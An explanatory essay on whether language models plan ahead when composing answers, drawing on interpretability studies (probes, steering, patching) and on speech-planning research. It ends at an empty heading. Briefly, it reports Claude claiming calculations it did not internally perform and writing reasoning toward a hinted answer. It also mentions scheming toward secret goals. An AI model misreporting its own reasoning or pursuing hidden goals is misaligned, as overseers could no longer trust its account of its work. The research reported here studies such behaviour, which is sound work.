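# Does composing knowledge into a coherent answer require planning, and how can we test for it?

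## What it means to retrieve, compose, plan and execute

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes answers one token at a time, yet those answers can combine facts from different places, put them in a sensible order and reach a conclusion. Researchers disagree about how much foresight this takes. Some think a model cannot write a coherent answer without some representation of where the answer is heading. Others think completing familiar patterns is enough, and still others treat planning as a matter of degree. They disagree partly because "planning" can mean anything from holding a rhyme word ready to working out a sequence of chess moves.

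The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" is a simple example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model might reply, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Recalling each of these two facts is retrieval, here from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Joining them is composition, which is needed because neither fact alone connects Dallas with Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas, the connecting entity that the question doesn't name, the bridge entity.

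Composition also covers arranging facts into connected text, and their order affects how much the model has to work out in advance. In the reply above, the model writes "Texas" halfway through, so it needs only one more fact to complete "the capital of Texas is". If the reply begins with "Austin", the model has to combine the facts before it writes anything. The wording adds small constraints, such as a verb that must agree with a noun still to come. A model could also have memorised the whole answer as one item, in which case it retrieves the answer without composing it.

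### How a transformer writes

Most of the models in this debate are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on the position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified:

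$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network holds at one token position after layer $\ell$. Since each layer adds to the list and does not overwrite it, something that an early layer contributed can survive to the top. After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token:

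$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the hidden state, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each attention unit reads the hidden states only at its own position and earlier ones, weights them, and writes the resulting mixture into its own position. The network can therefore still read at the thirtieth token whatever it computed at the tenth. The hidden states at the tenth token must yield a prediction for the eleventh, but they can also hold other information. A model that emits one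 token at a time can thus hold information about later tokens, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

However, attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output at earlier positions, so layers 1 to 30 at later positions cannot use a result that first appears in layer 30. Writing the result down makes it available to every layer, because the written token enters the model at the first layer. This is one reason a chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) can help. Once the model has written "Texas", it no longer has to carry that result internally.

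A model can write out a plan ("first the state, then its capital") or hold it only in its hidden activations. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind explicit and the second implicit. Other researchers call the second kind latent planning. We can't simply infer an implicit plan from an explicit one. When Claude wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no internal trace of it. When the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes wrote steps that led to that answer, so a hidden target may have produced the written reasoning.

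### Planning and execution

In the minimal sense, a model plans when it represents something that it will produce later, and this representation shapes what it produces in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which is likely to continue with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" is already active when the model chooses the article, and causes it to choose "an" over "a", the model has planned two words ahead. In pattern completion, by contrast, the model chooses each next piece of text from learned regularities, and no representation of a later target guides the choice. A model that improvises chooses each word only at the point of producing it, though it may still compute a great deal at each step.

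Execution is carrying out the steps of a plan while keeping track of what is done and what remains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish it from planning with the example of booking a flight. Planning is deciding to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then apply discounts, then choose. Executing that plan means retrieving each piece of information in turn and composing it with the results so far. Planning in this sense involves more than holding a single word ready, since it sets several steps and their order.

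One experiment isolated execution by giving the model both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned integers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

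Some of that is arithmetic. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$, so at 99 per cent per step the chance of success falls to about half after 69 steps. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, and fell further when the experimenters planted errors in earlier turns. Written reasoning helped a good deal. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps within a single turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. A wrong answer may therefore come from a bad plan or from a good plan badly executed, and the answer alone seldom shows which.

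In everyday use, "planning" usually means more than the minimal sense. A chess player, for example, compares several lines of play before choosing one. Some game-playing networks come closer to this than anything in the "accountant" example. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) cites work on a chess network that represents strong moves up to three half-moves ahead, and on an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban whose internal states encode the moves that solve it. But representing a future move is weaker evidence of such comparison than representing the rejected alternatives.

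Planning can also mean pursuing a goal over a long period. Hanna and Ameisen connect their work with scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal, but choosing an article to fit the noun that follows is very far from that. The minimal sense of planning doesn't involve conscious intention either. Nainani and colleagues mention "intentional processes" in their introduction, but their formal criteria don't test for intention. People plan ahead for the words they say, as Maar and colleagues point out, and presumably they seldom notice it.

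### Probes, steering and activation patching

All three methods work on hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the property is sentiment. Researchers run the model on positive and negative sentences, train the classifier to distinguish the two sets by their hidden states, and test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the hidden states carry information about sentiment, but the model may not use it. A flexible probe may even learn the task by itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on randomised labels.

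Steering intervenes. A linear probe for sentiment yields a direction in the space of hidden states, pointing from negative to positive. Subtracting a multiple of that direction while the model writes,

$$h' = h - \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, can turn the text from positive to negative. One can find directions without a probe, too: Maar and colleagues subtract the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". Steering shows that a change to the hidden state changes the output. If $\alpha$ is too large the output may turn to nonsense, and then the experiment says little about what the direction normally does.

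Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from a real run of the same model. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that the model completes with "Italy". Copying in one activation from a run on another prompt makes the model write "France" instead, so the copied activation carried information that determines which of the two countries the model names. In a related intervention on the Dallas question, Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

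Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, apply a probe and a patch to the hidden state at the line break in a rhyming couplet. Their prompt asks for a couplet and supplies a first line that ends in "fright", which the model might complete with a line ending in "night". The probe tries to predict the coming rhyme word from the hidden state. The patch replaces that state with one from a couplet on another rhyme, to test whether the new line then ends in the other sound. In the largest models of three families, the probe found rhyme information at the line break, but patching there redirected the rhyme in only one of the three. In the other two, the choice of rhyme seems to have depended on the last word of the first line instead.

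### Three published definitions

Hanna and Ameisen do not accept a successful probe as evidence of planning, because a probe can predict future tokens that a model writes without a plan. For example, if a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan to write them. The definitions that follow all require more than a successful probe, but their requirements differ.

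Nainani and colleagues work with features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits hidden states into many components, each ideally standing for one concept. They count a feature as planning if it meets two conditions. The first is future-token encoding, which requires a specific later token, the target, to rank among the top few when the feature is converted directly into token scores. The second is precursor influence. When the experimenters suppress the feature at an early position and let the model continue writing, the very next token must change, at least one token between that one and the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output. A feature that encodes the target but affects the text only just before the target appears counts as improvisation. Features that encode no later token form a third class, and a "can't say" class includes cases where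 the target already occurs in the prompt or suppression ruins the text.

Maar and colleagues split planning into two stages. Forward planning creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning uses them to generate the tokens leading up to it. Planning is successful when the representations causally affect the goal token and the tokens in between make that goal token more likely. In one of their examples, a first line ends in "wing" and the Gemma2 9B model continues, "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering the model towards the sound "-ight" changes the rhyme word and several of the words before it, giving "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

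For Hanna and Ameisen, too, the representation must do two things. It must cause the model to produce a particular token or concept at least two positions later, and it must cause the model to produce a context that licenses that token, meaning one the token fits into. They contrast "an accountant", where "an" depends on the noun that follows, with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing the representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow whatever the capital was, so the representation did not cause the context. This case would also fail the other two definitions, because no word between "Texas" and "Austin" depends on the target.

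Maar and colleagues differ from Nainani and colleagues on what the target of planning can be. For Maar and colleagues, it can be a property of the goal token, such as its rhyme, so a model that had chosen the sound "-ight" but not yet the word would be planning. Nainani and colleagues look for a specific token, so their test could easily miss this case.

They also differ over what it means to shape the words in between. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in those words, as long as the target disappears too. A feature that merely keeps the sentence on its topic might pass this test, because suppressing it could lead the model to write a fluent sentence about something else, without the target. Maar and colleagues check whether the intermediate words lead to the target. They take the second line of a couplet, delete its last word, hide the first line, and count how often the model fills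 the gap with the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen likewise test whether the words a model writes under steering make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did. This seems the better requirement, because it separates words that prepare for the target from words that happen to change with it. The difference in definitions probably explains some of the conflict in the results on rhyme. Maar and colleagues report planning in models from one billion parameters upwards, Hanna and Ameisen find little planning that affects earlier words in the line, and Nainani and colleagues find none in the small model Gemma-2-2B.

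### Three claims about planning

The claim that a task requires planning is about every system that could do the task. The claim that a given model plans is about what happens inside that model on particular prompts. The claim that planning improves the result is about how a system's output with the plan compares with its output without it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

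A single success without planning refutes the claim that a task requires it. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no part of its computation that met both of their conditions for planning. If the model did not plan, completing this couplet does not require planning. But they looked only at features in the feed-forward outputs, within circuits that had to recover at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction, so they could have missed a plan elsewhere.

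We learn much less about the task from a model that does plan. On the same couplet, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready before it began the second line, but the model may plan even when it doesn't need to. Even if suppressing the plan had completely ruined the rhyme, that would show only that this model depends on its plan for this prompt, and another model might still rhyme without one.

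Planning does not always help. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for words like "accountant", their models became worse at choosing "an" where it was correct, but hardly worse at choosing "a", the more common article and the models' default. A model can also plan for the wrong output. Nainani and colleagues describe a programming problem on which a model represented a token from an incorrect formula. When they suppressed that representation, the model reached the correct formula.

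Whether a task requires planning also depends on which questions the task includes. A system can answer the single question about Dallas with a stored "Austin", and it can answer any fixed set of questions from a long enough list of stored answers. The claim that a task requires planning is therefore meaningful only when the range of questions is open-ended and the system is too small to have stored all the answers.

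## The view that coherent composition requires a plan

According to the most demanding view of planning, a system can write connected text only if it represents something about the later words while it produces the earlier ones. The case for this view began in psychology, before language models existed, as an attack on the idea that each word or movement simply triggers the next. How engineers built text generators also seems to support it, as does the relation between the probability of the next token and the text that follows.

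### Lashley's argument against chains

In the first half of the twentieth century, American behaviourists explained sequences of behaviour as reflex chains, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next movement. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley rejected this account in a 1951 paper. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) summarise his evidence in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. People can keep moving when their sensory feedback is interrupted. They also perform some sequences too fast for feedback from one element to trigger the next, and *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing and playing an instrument as examples. People also make errors that suggest they have prepared later actions in advance.

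Slips of the tongue are the clearest case of such errors. When a speaker swaps two words, the later word must already have been available at the earlier position. Nouns usually swap with nouns and verbs with verbs, which suggests that the speaker also had a grammatical frame in mind. Rosenbaum and colleagues also give the example of a baseball announcer who says "two out and one runs" instead of "two outs and one run". The "s" in "runs" is pronounced "z", as is normal after "run", but in "outs" it would have been pronounced "s". The announcer seems to have planned a plural ending before settling its sound.

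Lashley also used a sentence in which one sound occurs six times, spelled "wright", "right", "rite" or "write". A different word follows each time, such as "on" after the first, "thinks" after the second and "that" after the third. If the sound alone triggered the next word, the speaker would have no basis for choosing among these words. Lashley concluded that some overarching state must govern the whole sequence. According to *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995), he proposed instead that several responses become active in parallel and "schemata for action" put them in order.

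Much of this doesn't apply to a transformer. The network reads all of the preceding text, so it can distinguish the second "right" from the first by the words before it. Speed isn't a problem either, because the software appends each token before the next forward pass begins. Lashley refuted chains in which only the last element determines the next, and a language model doesn't work that way. The argument from errors applies better, since signs that a later word is already active would be evidence that a network plans, though not that it has to.

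### From plans to speech

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram treated plans as central to psychology. They defined a plan as a hierarchical process that controls the order of a set of operations. Its basic unit is a loop called TOTE (test, operate, test, exit). For example, a person hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes, checks again and stops when it is. According to the notes on the book in *Typing Systematic Analysis*, a plan, unlike a chain, includes the intention to carry out the end part, and a person executing a plan keeps it in quick-access working memory.

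Hierarchical control and the representation of a later step are easy to confuse. Rosenbaum and colleagues liken a plan to a short computer program that produces the rows 123, 234, 345, 456 and 567. It consists of two nested loops and the rule

$$y(i,j) = i + (j - 1),$$

where $i$ is the row and $j$ the position within it. The program controls the order hierarchically, but when it computes the opening 1, it holds no representation of the closing 7. So even if speech requires hierarchical control, it doesn't follow that speakers represent their later words. That takes the further condition about the end part, or something like the description that Rosenbaum and colleagues also offer, of a plan as a memory for what is to come.

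In Willem Levelt's 1989 book *Speaking*, a speaker forms a message, selects words and their grammatical roles, retrieves their sounds and then articulates them. These processes overlap. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, quote Levelt's principle that each component starts once it receives "a minimal amount of its characteristic input". They give the example of a speaker who wants to say that 17 is the sum of 10 and 7. If the concept of ten becomes active first, the speaker can say "ten" before knowing exactly how the sentence will end. The speaker will then probably continue "and seven make seventeen", and can no longer begin with "Seventeen is the sum of".

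In Levelt's account, speakers therefore intend to say something before they start, but they need not have chosen the later words. In a 1986 experiment by Kathryn Bock, people who had just seen the word "worship" and then looked at a picture of lightning striking a church tended to make the church the subject, as in "the church is being struck by lightning". The concept that came to mind first went first, and the speaker then made the rest of the sentence passive to fit.

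### How far ahead people plan

Ferreira and Swets tested whether speakers could begin a sentence before they had worked out how it ended. They asked three groups of 32 people to add two two-digit numbers and say the answer. The first group said only the sum, the second said "[sum] is the answer", and the third said "The answer is [sum]". If people work out what they will say as they go, the third group should have started sooner, because they could add the numbers while saying "the answer is". But all three groups took about as long to start. On problems without carrying, they started after 2,299, 2,307 and 2,281 milliseconds, respectively.

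The experimenters also varied the difficulty of the tens and the ones separately. In 21 + 22, both columns are easy to add, and in 21 + 26 the ones are harder. English speakers say the tens first, so they could have started saying "forty" while still adding the ones. But a harder ones column also delayed the start, even for people who said the sum by itself. Problems with carrying took even longer, between 3,145 and 3,862 milliseconds depending on the size of the sum. The participants apparently worked out the whole answer before they spoke.

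Participants in the first experiment had no reason to hurry, so Ferreira and Swets ran another with 50 people and a deadline. A bar on the screen shrank for two to four seconds until a loud beep sounded, and participants had to start speaking before the beep. The problem stayed on the screen, whereas in the first experiment it had vanished as soon as they spoke. Everyone answered in the form "The answer is [sum]". On the same problems, people now started speaking after 634 milliseconds, only slightly longer than people in another study took to read a single word aloud (608 milliseconds). They were right on 96 per cent of trials, compared with 94 per cent without the deadline.

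The figures below are the extra time that a harder column cost. Those without a deadline combine all three forms of answer.

| Harder column | Delay before speaking, no deadline | Delay before speaking, deadline | Extra time on "the answer is", deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | 203 ms | No reliable effect | 30 ms |
| Ones | 274 ms | 26 ms | 42 ms |

Under the deadline, people did much of the arithmetic while speaking, and stretched out "the answer is" to make time for it. Hesitations such as "uh" were rare, but 19 of the 21 came right after "is", just before the sum. Harder sums still delayed the start of the sentence a little, even though people said the ones digit last, so they had evidently begun some work on the end of the sentence before saying the first word.

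Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers can choose how far ahead to plan. Without a deadline, their participants planned more than they needed to. With one, they took about half a second longer to say the sentence but finished about a second sooner overall. Lee, Brown-Schmidt and Watson likewise note that the size of the chunks people plan varies with context, and Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) cite experiments in which speakers sometimes prepared only one object before starting to describe several.

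These results give little support to the claim that coherent speech requires a complete plan. People began fluent, correct answers before finishing the sum, and planning longer made them no more accurate. But the experiment made it easy to calculate while speaking, because the opening words "the answer is" fit any sum, just as "the capital of Texas is" fits any city. If participants had had to say "an even number, 48" or "a prime, 47", they would have needed to know something about the result before they could safely start.

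Ferreira has proposed a model of speech in which some minimal planning is unavoidable. In this model, each verb comes with a clause structure that has slots for a subject and an object. A phrase such as "the answer" can become a subject only when a verb supplies the slot, so the speaker must have both the subject and the verb before starting the sentence. The model therefore makes planning strictly necessary, but only for grammar and only as far ahead as the verb. This conclusion also depends on Ferreira's account of how people build sentences. Nothing in a transformer's architecture requires it to give "the answer" a grammatical role before writing it.

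### Content plans in text generators

Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (2000) sets out the classical design for programs that turn data into text. The program first selects and orders the information to convey. It then plans the sentences, choosing which facts to combine, which words to use and how to refer to each thing. Finally, it produces grammatical text.

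Suppose such a program has to summarise a month's weather records. It might select the heavy rain, the low temperatures and the dry final week. It puts the general facts before the exception, combines the first two and writes, "March was wet and cold, but the last week was dry." The program has always chosen the contrast before it writes "but", because it finishes planning the content before it starts wording it.

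The pipeline gives us good reason to think that these matters have to be settled, but not that a system must settle them in advance. A writer who has put down "March was wet and cold, but" can then look through the records for something that contrasts. Engineers also had practical reasons to separate the stages, since separate modules are easier to build and correct. Modern language models write fluent summaries without any such pipeline in their design, though training may have produced something similar inside them.

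One can also test a plan by adding it to a language model from outside. *Plan×RAG* (Verma, Midigeshi and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that look up documents before they answer, so retrieval here includes finding facts in documents as well as recalling them from the model's weights. These systems usually retrieve documents for the question and then reason over them. In Plan×RAG, a language model first breaks the question into a graph of smaller questions, each of which a single document should be able to answer. Placeholders stand for answers the system doesn't have yet. The system works through the graph in order, fills in the placeholders as it goes, and combines the results at the end.

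In one of their examples, the system has to find the birth year of the football coach who led the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks in his third season there. The plan is to identify the coach, then check when he took the job and whether 2007 was his third season, and finally find when he was born. With this plan, the system answered 1945, the correct year for Steve Spurrier. Self-RAG, a competing system trained to decide when to look something up, answered 1960. Verma and colleagues report that their design reduces false statements and makes each statement easier to trace to a document.

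However, the planned system differs from its competitors in more than the plan. One component decides whether the system needs another document, and another picks the most relevant one. The number of calls to these components and to the retriever grows roughly as $2ns + n$ for $n$ sub-questions with answers of $s$ segments each, or about 20 calls for four sub-questions and two segments. Some of the benefit may come from this extra searching and checking. A cleaner comparison would give both systems the same components and the same number of calls, so that they differed only in the plan. Even if the planned system clearly did better, that would show only that a plan helps, not that coherent composition requires one.

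### Early words that depend on later ones

The most direct argument for necessity in language models starts from the probability of the next token. Take again the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose for simplicity that only three continuations are possible: "an accountant" with probability 0.6, "an actuary" with 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" with 0.3. What probability should the model give to "an"? If $c$ is the prompt and $n$ the coming noun,

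$$p(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_n p(n \mid c)\, p(\text{an} \mid n, c) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The same holds for any next token. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete continuations that begin with it:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \sum_y p(x_{t+1}, y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

where $y$ runs over everything that could follow $x_{t+1}$. It is tempting to conclude that a model that predicts the next token well must already have considered what comes after it. On this argument, planning would be part of the task of prediction itself.

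The conclusion doesn't follow. The equation relates probabilities to one another and holds however a system computes them. Training never shows the model the sum. It shows the model texts, and in our example 70 per cent of those that begin with this prompt continue with "an". If the model gives "an" a probability of $q$, its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1 - q).$$

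This is smallest when $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$. The calculation involves no nouns, so a model can learn the value from how often each article follows the prompt, without representing "accountant", "actuary" or "bookkeeper".

It can then choose a noun to suit the article. After "an", the right probability is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, for "accountant" and about 0.14 for "actuary". After "a", "bookkeeper" is certain. The model will write "an accountant" with probability 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.6, and the other two phrases will also keep their original rates. An improviser with the right probabilities thus produces the same mixture of texts as a planner that picks the noun first, so nobody can tell them apart by their output alone. This is true of texts of any length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it.

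A defender of necessity can reply with the better argument that a real model gets prompts it has never seen, for which it has no counts of articles to rely on. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, which has little to do with the word's meaning. "Accountant" and "bookkeeper", for example, are close in meaning but take different articles. For thousands of new descriptions of occupations, a model probably has no good way to choose the article without representing the noun. The models that Hanna and Ameisen studied seem to choose "an" this way, at least in part. But this argument shows only that representing the noun is the efficient solution, not that it is the only possible one.

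It is also easier for a model to be coherent than to match the right probabilities. If it writes "a" when "an accountant" would have been better, it can continue with "chartered accountant" and readers won't notice. If it announces three reasons when it has only two, it can usually find a third. Early words restrict what can follow, but many continuations often satisfy the restriction, and a fluent writer needs to find only one.

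The argument from early words supports the claim that correct answers require planning better than the claim that coherent answers do. If a reply to a difficult question begins with "No" and then gives reasons, the verdict should depend on reasons the model has not yet written. A model that guesses can still defend its guess coherently, but the defence will be wrong whenever the guess is. To be reliably right, the model must do much of the reasoning before the first word or write the reasons before the verdict. The argument therefore supports planning as a requirement for correctness only when the answer states its conclusion first.

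### Who makes the claim about language models

Researchers who find planning in language models usually present it as a fact about the models they tested. Maar and colleagues come close to the question of necessity when they ask whether models' ability to write coherent text results from some form of implicit planning. They answer with evidence from 23 models and describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism. But models trained in similar ways may share a method that the task doesn't require. Maar and colleagues themselves say that a system can handle rhythm and rhyme well enough with limited planning, and they cite earlier poetry generators that used fairly simple tools.

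Maar and colleagues also discuss an objection from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), who argue that a system which takes the same time over every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues think this applies to implicit planning as well. If it does, coherence cannot require principled planning, because language models can plainly write coherent text without reasoning in writing first. Coherence could still require a simpler kind of planning. Maar and colleagues think models plausibly do plan in a simpler, heuristic way, as people do despite their own limited ability to plan.

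## The view that pattern completion is enough

People planned much of the text that language models learn from. An essayist may choose a conclusion first and then arrange the arguments to lead up to it. The finished essay shows traces of this planning, such as an introduction that announces what is coming and objections that precede their replies. On the opposing view, a model that has learned these regularities from millions of essays can write another with the same structure without representing any conclusion when it begins. The foresight that readers notice would then come from the people who wrote the training texts.

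Fairy tales show how far pattern completion can go without planning. In 1928, the folklorist Vladimir Propp identified 31 kinds of event in a collection of Russian tales. They come in a fixed order, although most tales leave some out. For example, a villain does harm, and the hero leaves home, obtains a magical object, defeats the villain, returns and marries. A program could write plots by picking each event only from those that tend to follow the last one. Many of these plots would end in weddings and might look planned to a reader, although the program picks each earlier event without using any information about the ending.

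### Form without intent

The best-known statement of the view is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by the probabilities of how those forms combine and without reference to meaning. People, by contrast, speak to convey something, and they keep track of what their listeners know. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that readers are so used to working out what a writer meant that they do it even when there is no writer, and they conclude that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

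One of their examples is a text by GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, about the leader of a Russian mercenary group. It gives his year of birth and then lists his posts as intelligence officer, adviser, deputy and battalion commander, mostly in order of date. Biographies usually follow this order, so a model could have produced the text by adding one plausible post after another, even though it reads as if the writer had the whole career in mind.

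Bender and her co-authors deny that models have communicative intent, which is different from planning in the minimal sense. In Levelt's account of speech, a speaker starts from a message, and a system without intent has no message to start from. It could still have the word "accountant" ready when it chooses between "a" and "an", because which word follows the article is a matter of form. A stochastic parrot could therefore plan a few words ahead, and only the word "haphazardly" in their description of it would no longer fit.

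The authors also claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, notes the easy rebuttal that much of the internet consists of people sharing their thoughts with others, but answers that the data preserve the form of this sharing and lose the intent behind it.

We can say the same about planning, but the parallel is weaker. Planning is a way of computing, and training may favour it if it helps the model predict texts that people planned. Whether it helps depends on how well simpler regularities predict the same texts, and we can't determine that from the data or the training objective.

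Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has kept to her position. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models manipulate only form, and in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that people imagine a mind behind the text where none exists. Her *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026) returns to a thought experiment she published with Alexander Koller in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts off one of the islanders and replies in their place. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

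A model trained on internet text might do better than the octopus, since that text includes a lot about bears. In any case, the thought experiment is about meaning, and the octopus fails because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. The thought experiment doesn't show whether a system that learns only from form could plan a later word.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, also object to the vocabulary of the debate. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 against naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He said programmers should call it "G0034" and then see whether they can convince anyone that it understands something. The term "planning feature" could mislead in the same way. The published definitions of planning partly meet this objection because they depend on what a feature encodes and what happens when researchers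 suppress it, whatever its name.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works in automated planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasts language models with databases, which return exactly what someone stored in them. A language model instead reconstructs a likely completion word by word, so it may return a stored text, a garbled version of it or a mixture of several. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval and thinks observers sometimes mistake it for reasoning.

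He gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer, but later candidates could have read the answer beforehand. An interviewer can't tell from a correct reply whether the candidate worked it out or had read it.

Kambhampati thinks that many claims about planning in language models confuse general knowledge about plans with plans that someone could execute. A model can produce a convincing wedding plan because many people have published advice on weddings, but the plan may still not work. For example, the caterer may need the number of guests before the invitations have gone out.

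Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to be a harder case for Kambhampati. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), he, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes. Each training example contained a record of a search through the maze, followed by the solution. The researchers then trained other models on records unrelated to the maze being solved. These models did about as well, and better on some unfamiliar mazes. The written search looked like planning, but its content was apparently not what helped.

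This is good evidence against treating a written search as a report of how the model found its solution, but much weaker evidence against planning. The models still had to find a path, and if the written steps did not lead them to it, the hidden computation must have contributed more to finding it.

### Formulas and traditions

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, states the view more directly than Bender does. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he writes that large language models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems, or anything of that sort". He regards them as a new form of information retrieval. They are probability models of text, and a prompt selects the part of the distribution that follows similar text. Telling a model to be an agent makes it produce the kind of text that follows a description of an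 agent.

The previous section's best argument for planning was that models get prompts they have never seen. Shalizi explains their success on these by smoothing, which means treating contexts that look different as similar. A simple smoother estimates the probability of the next token $x$ after a new context $c$ from past contexts $c_i$ and the tokens $x_i$ that followed them:

$$\hat{p}(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_i K(c, c_i)\, \mathbf{1}[x_i = x]}{\sum_i K(c, c_i)}$$

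$K$ measures how similar two contexts are, and $\mathbf{1}[x_i = x]$ is 1 if $x$ followed the past context and 0 if another token did. Suppose the new prompt is "The woman who does the theatre's accounts is". Two past contexts with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 continued with "an", and one with a similarity of 0.2 continued with "a". The smoother gives "an" a probability of 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87, without using any noun that might come next. A language model doesn't keep a list of past contexts, but Shalizi thinks parts of it, including attention, serve the same function as $K$.

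However, similar occupations can take different articles, so $K$ has to group contexts by the upcoming noun. A network that does this is close to representing the noun, so smoothing and planning may be two descriptions of the same computation. Shalizi says that his argument does not depend on the models' "innards", but planning in the minimal sense depends entirely on what happens inside them. His reasons count mainly against attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to the models.

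In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) argued that models generate text by formula, and that much of human culture is formulaic too. Scientific papers in one field, for example, share a structure and many phrases. The classic case is the oral epic. Albert Lord, whose book *The Singer of Tales* (1960) Shalizi cites, studied South Slavic singers who composed long songs as they performed them, using stock phrases that fit the metre. The essay *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* develops the comparison and likens models to the traditions themselves, as shared material from which people make particular stories.

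Formulas also explain a familiar kind of error. Shalizi showed his audience a text about himself that was, he said, "all wrong about *me*" but completely right about many people like him. A model that has learned the usual shape of an academic's life can fill every slot with something plausible, and the result is coherent because it follows that shape, even where the facts are wrong.

Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored, for example in signs and chains of reasoning. Stored reasoning spares people from working everything out again. A student who follows the standard steps of a proof by induction relies on a plan that mathematicians made long ago. Similarly, a tradition could supply a language model with a plan that the model only has to execute.

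But executing an inherited plan may require some foresight. When a model writes "There are two reasons", it may already represent the second reason, or it may find one later. Shalizi also points out that a transformer is a Markov chain, a process in which the next token's probabilities depend only on a limited stretch of preceding text. But that stretch can be very long, and the network could compute a plan from it at each step.

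### Block's machine

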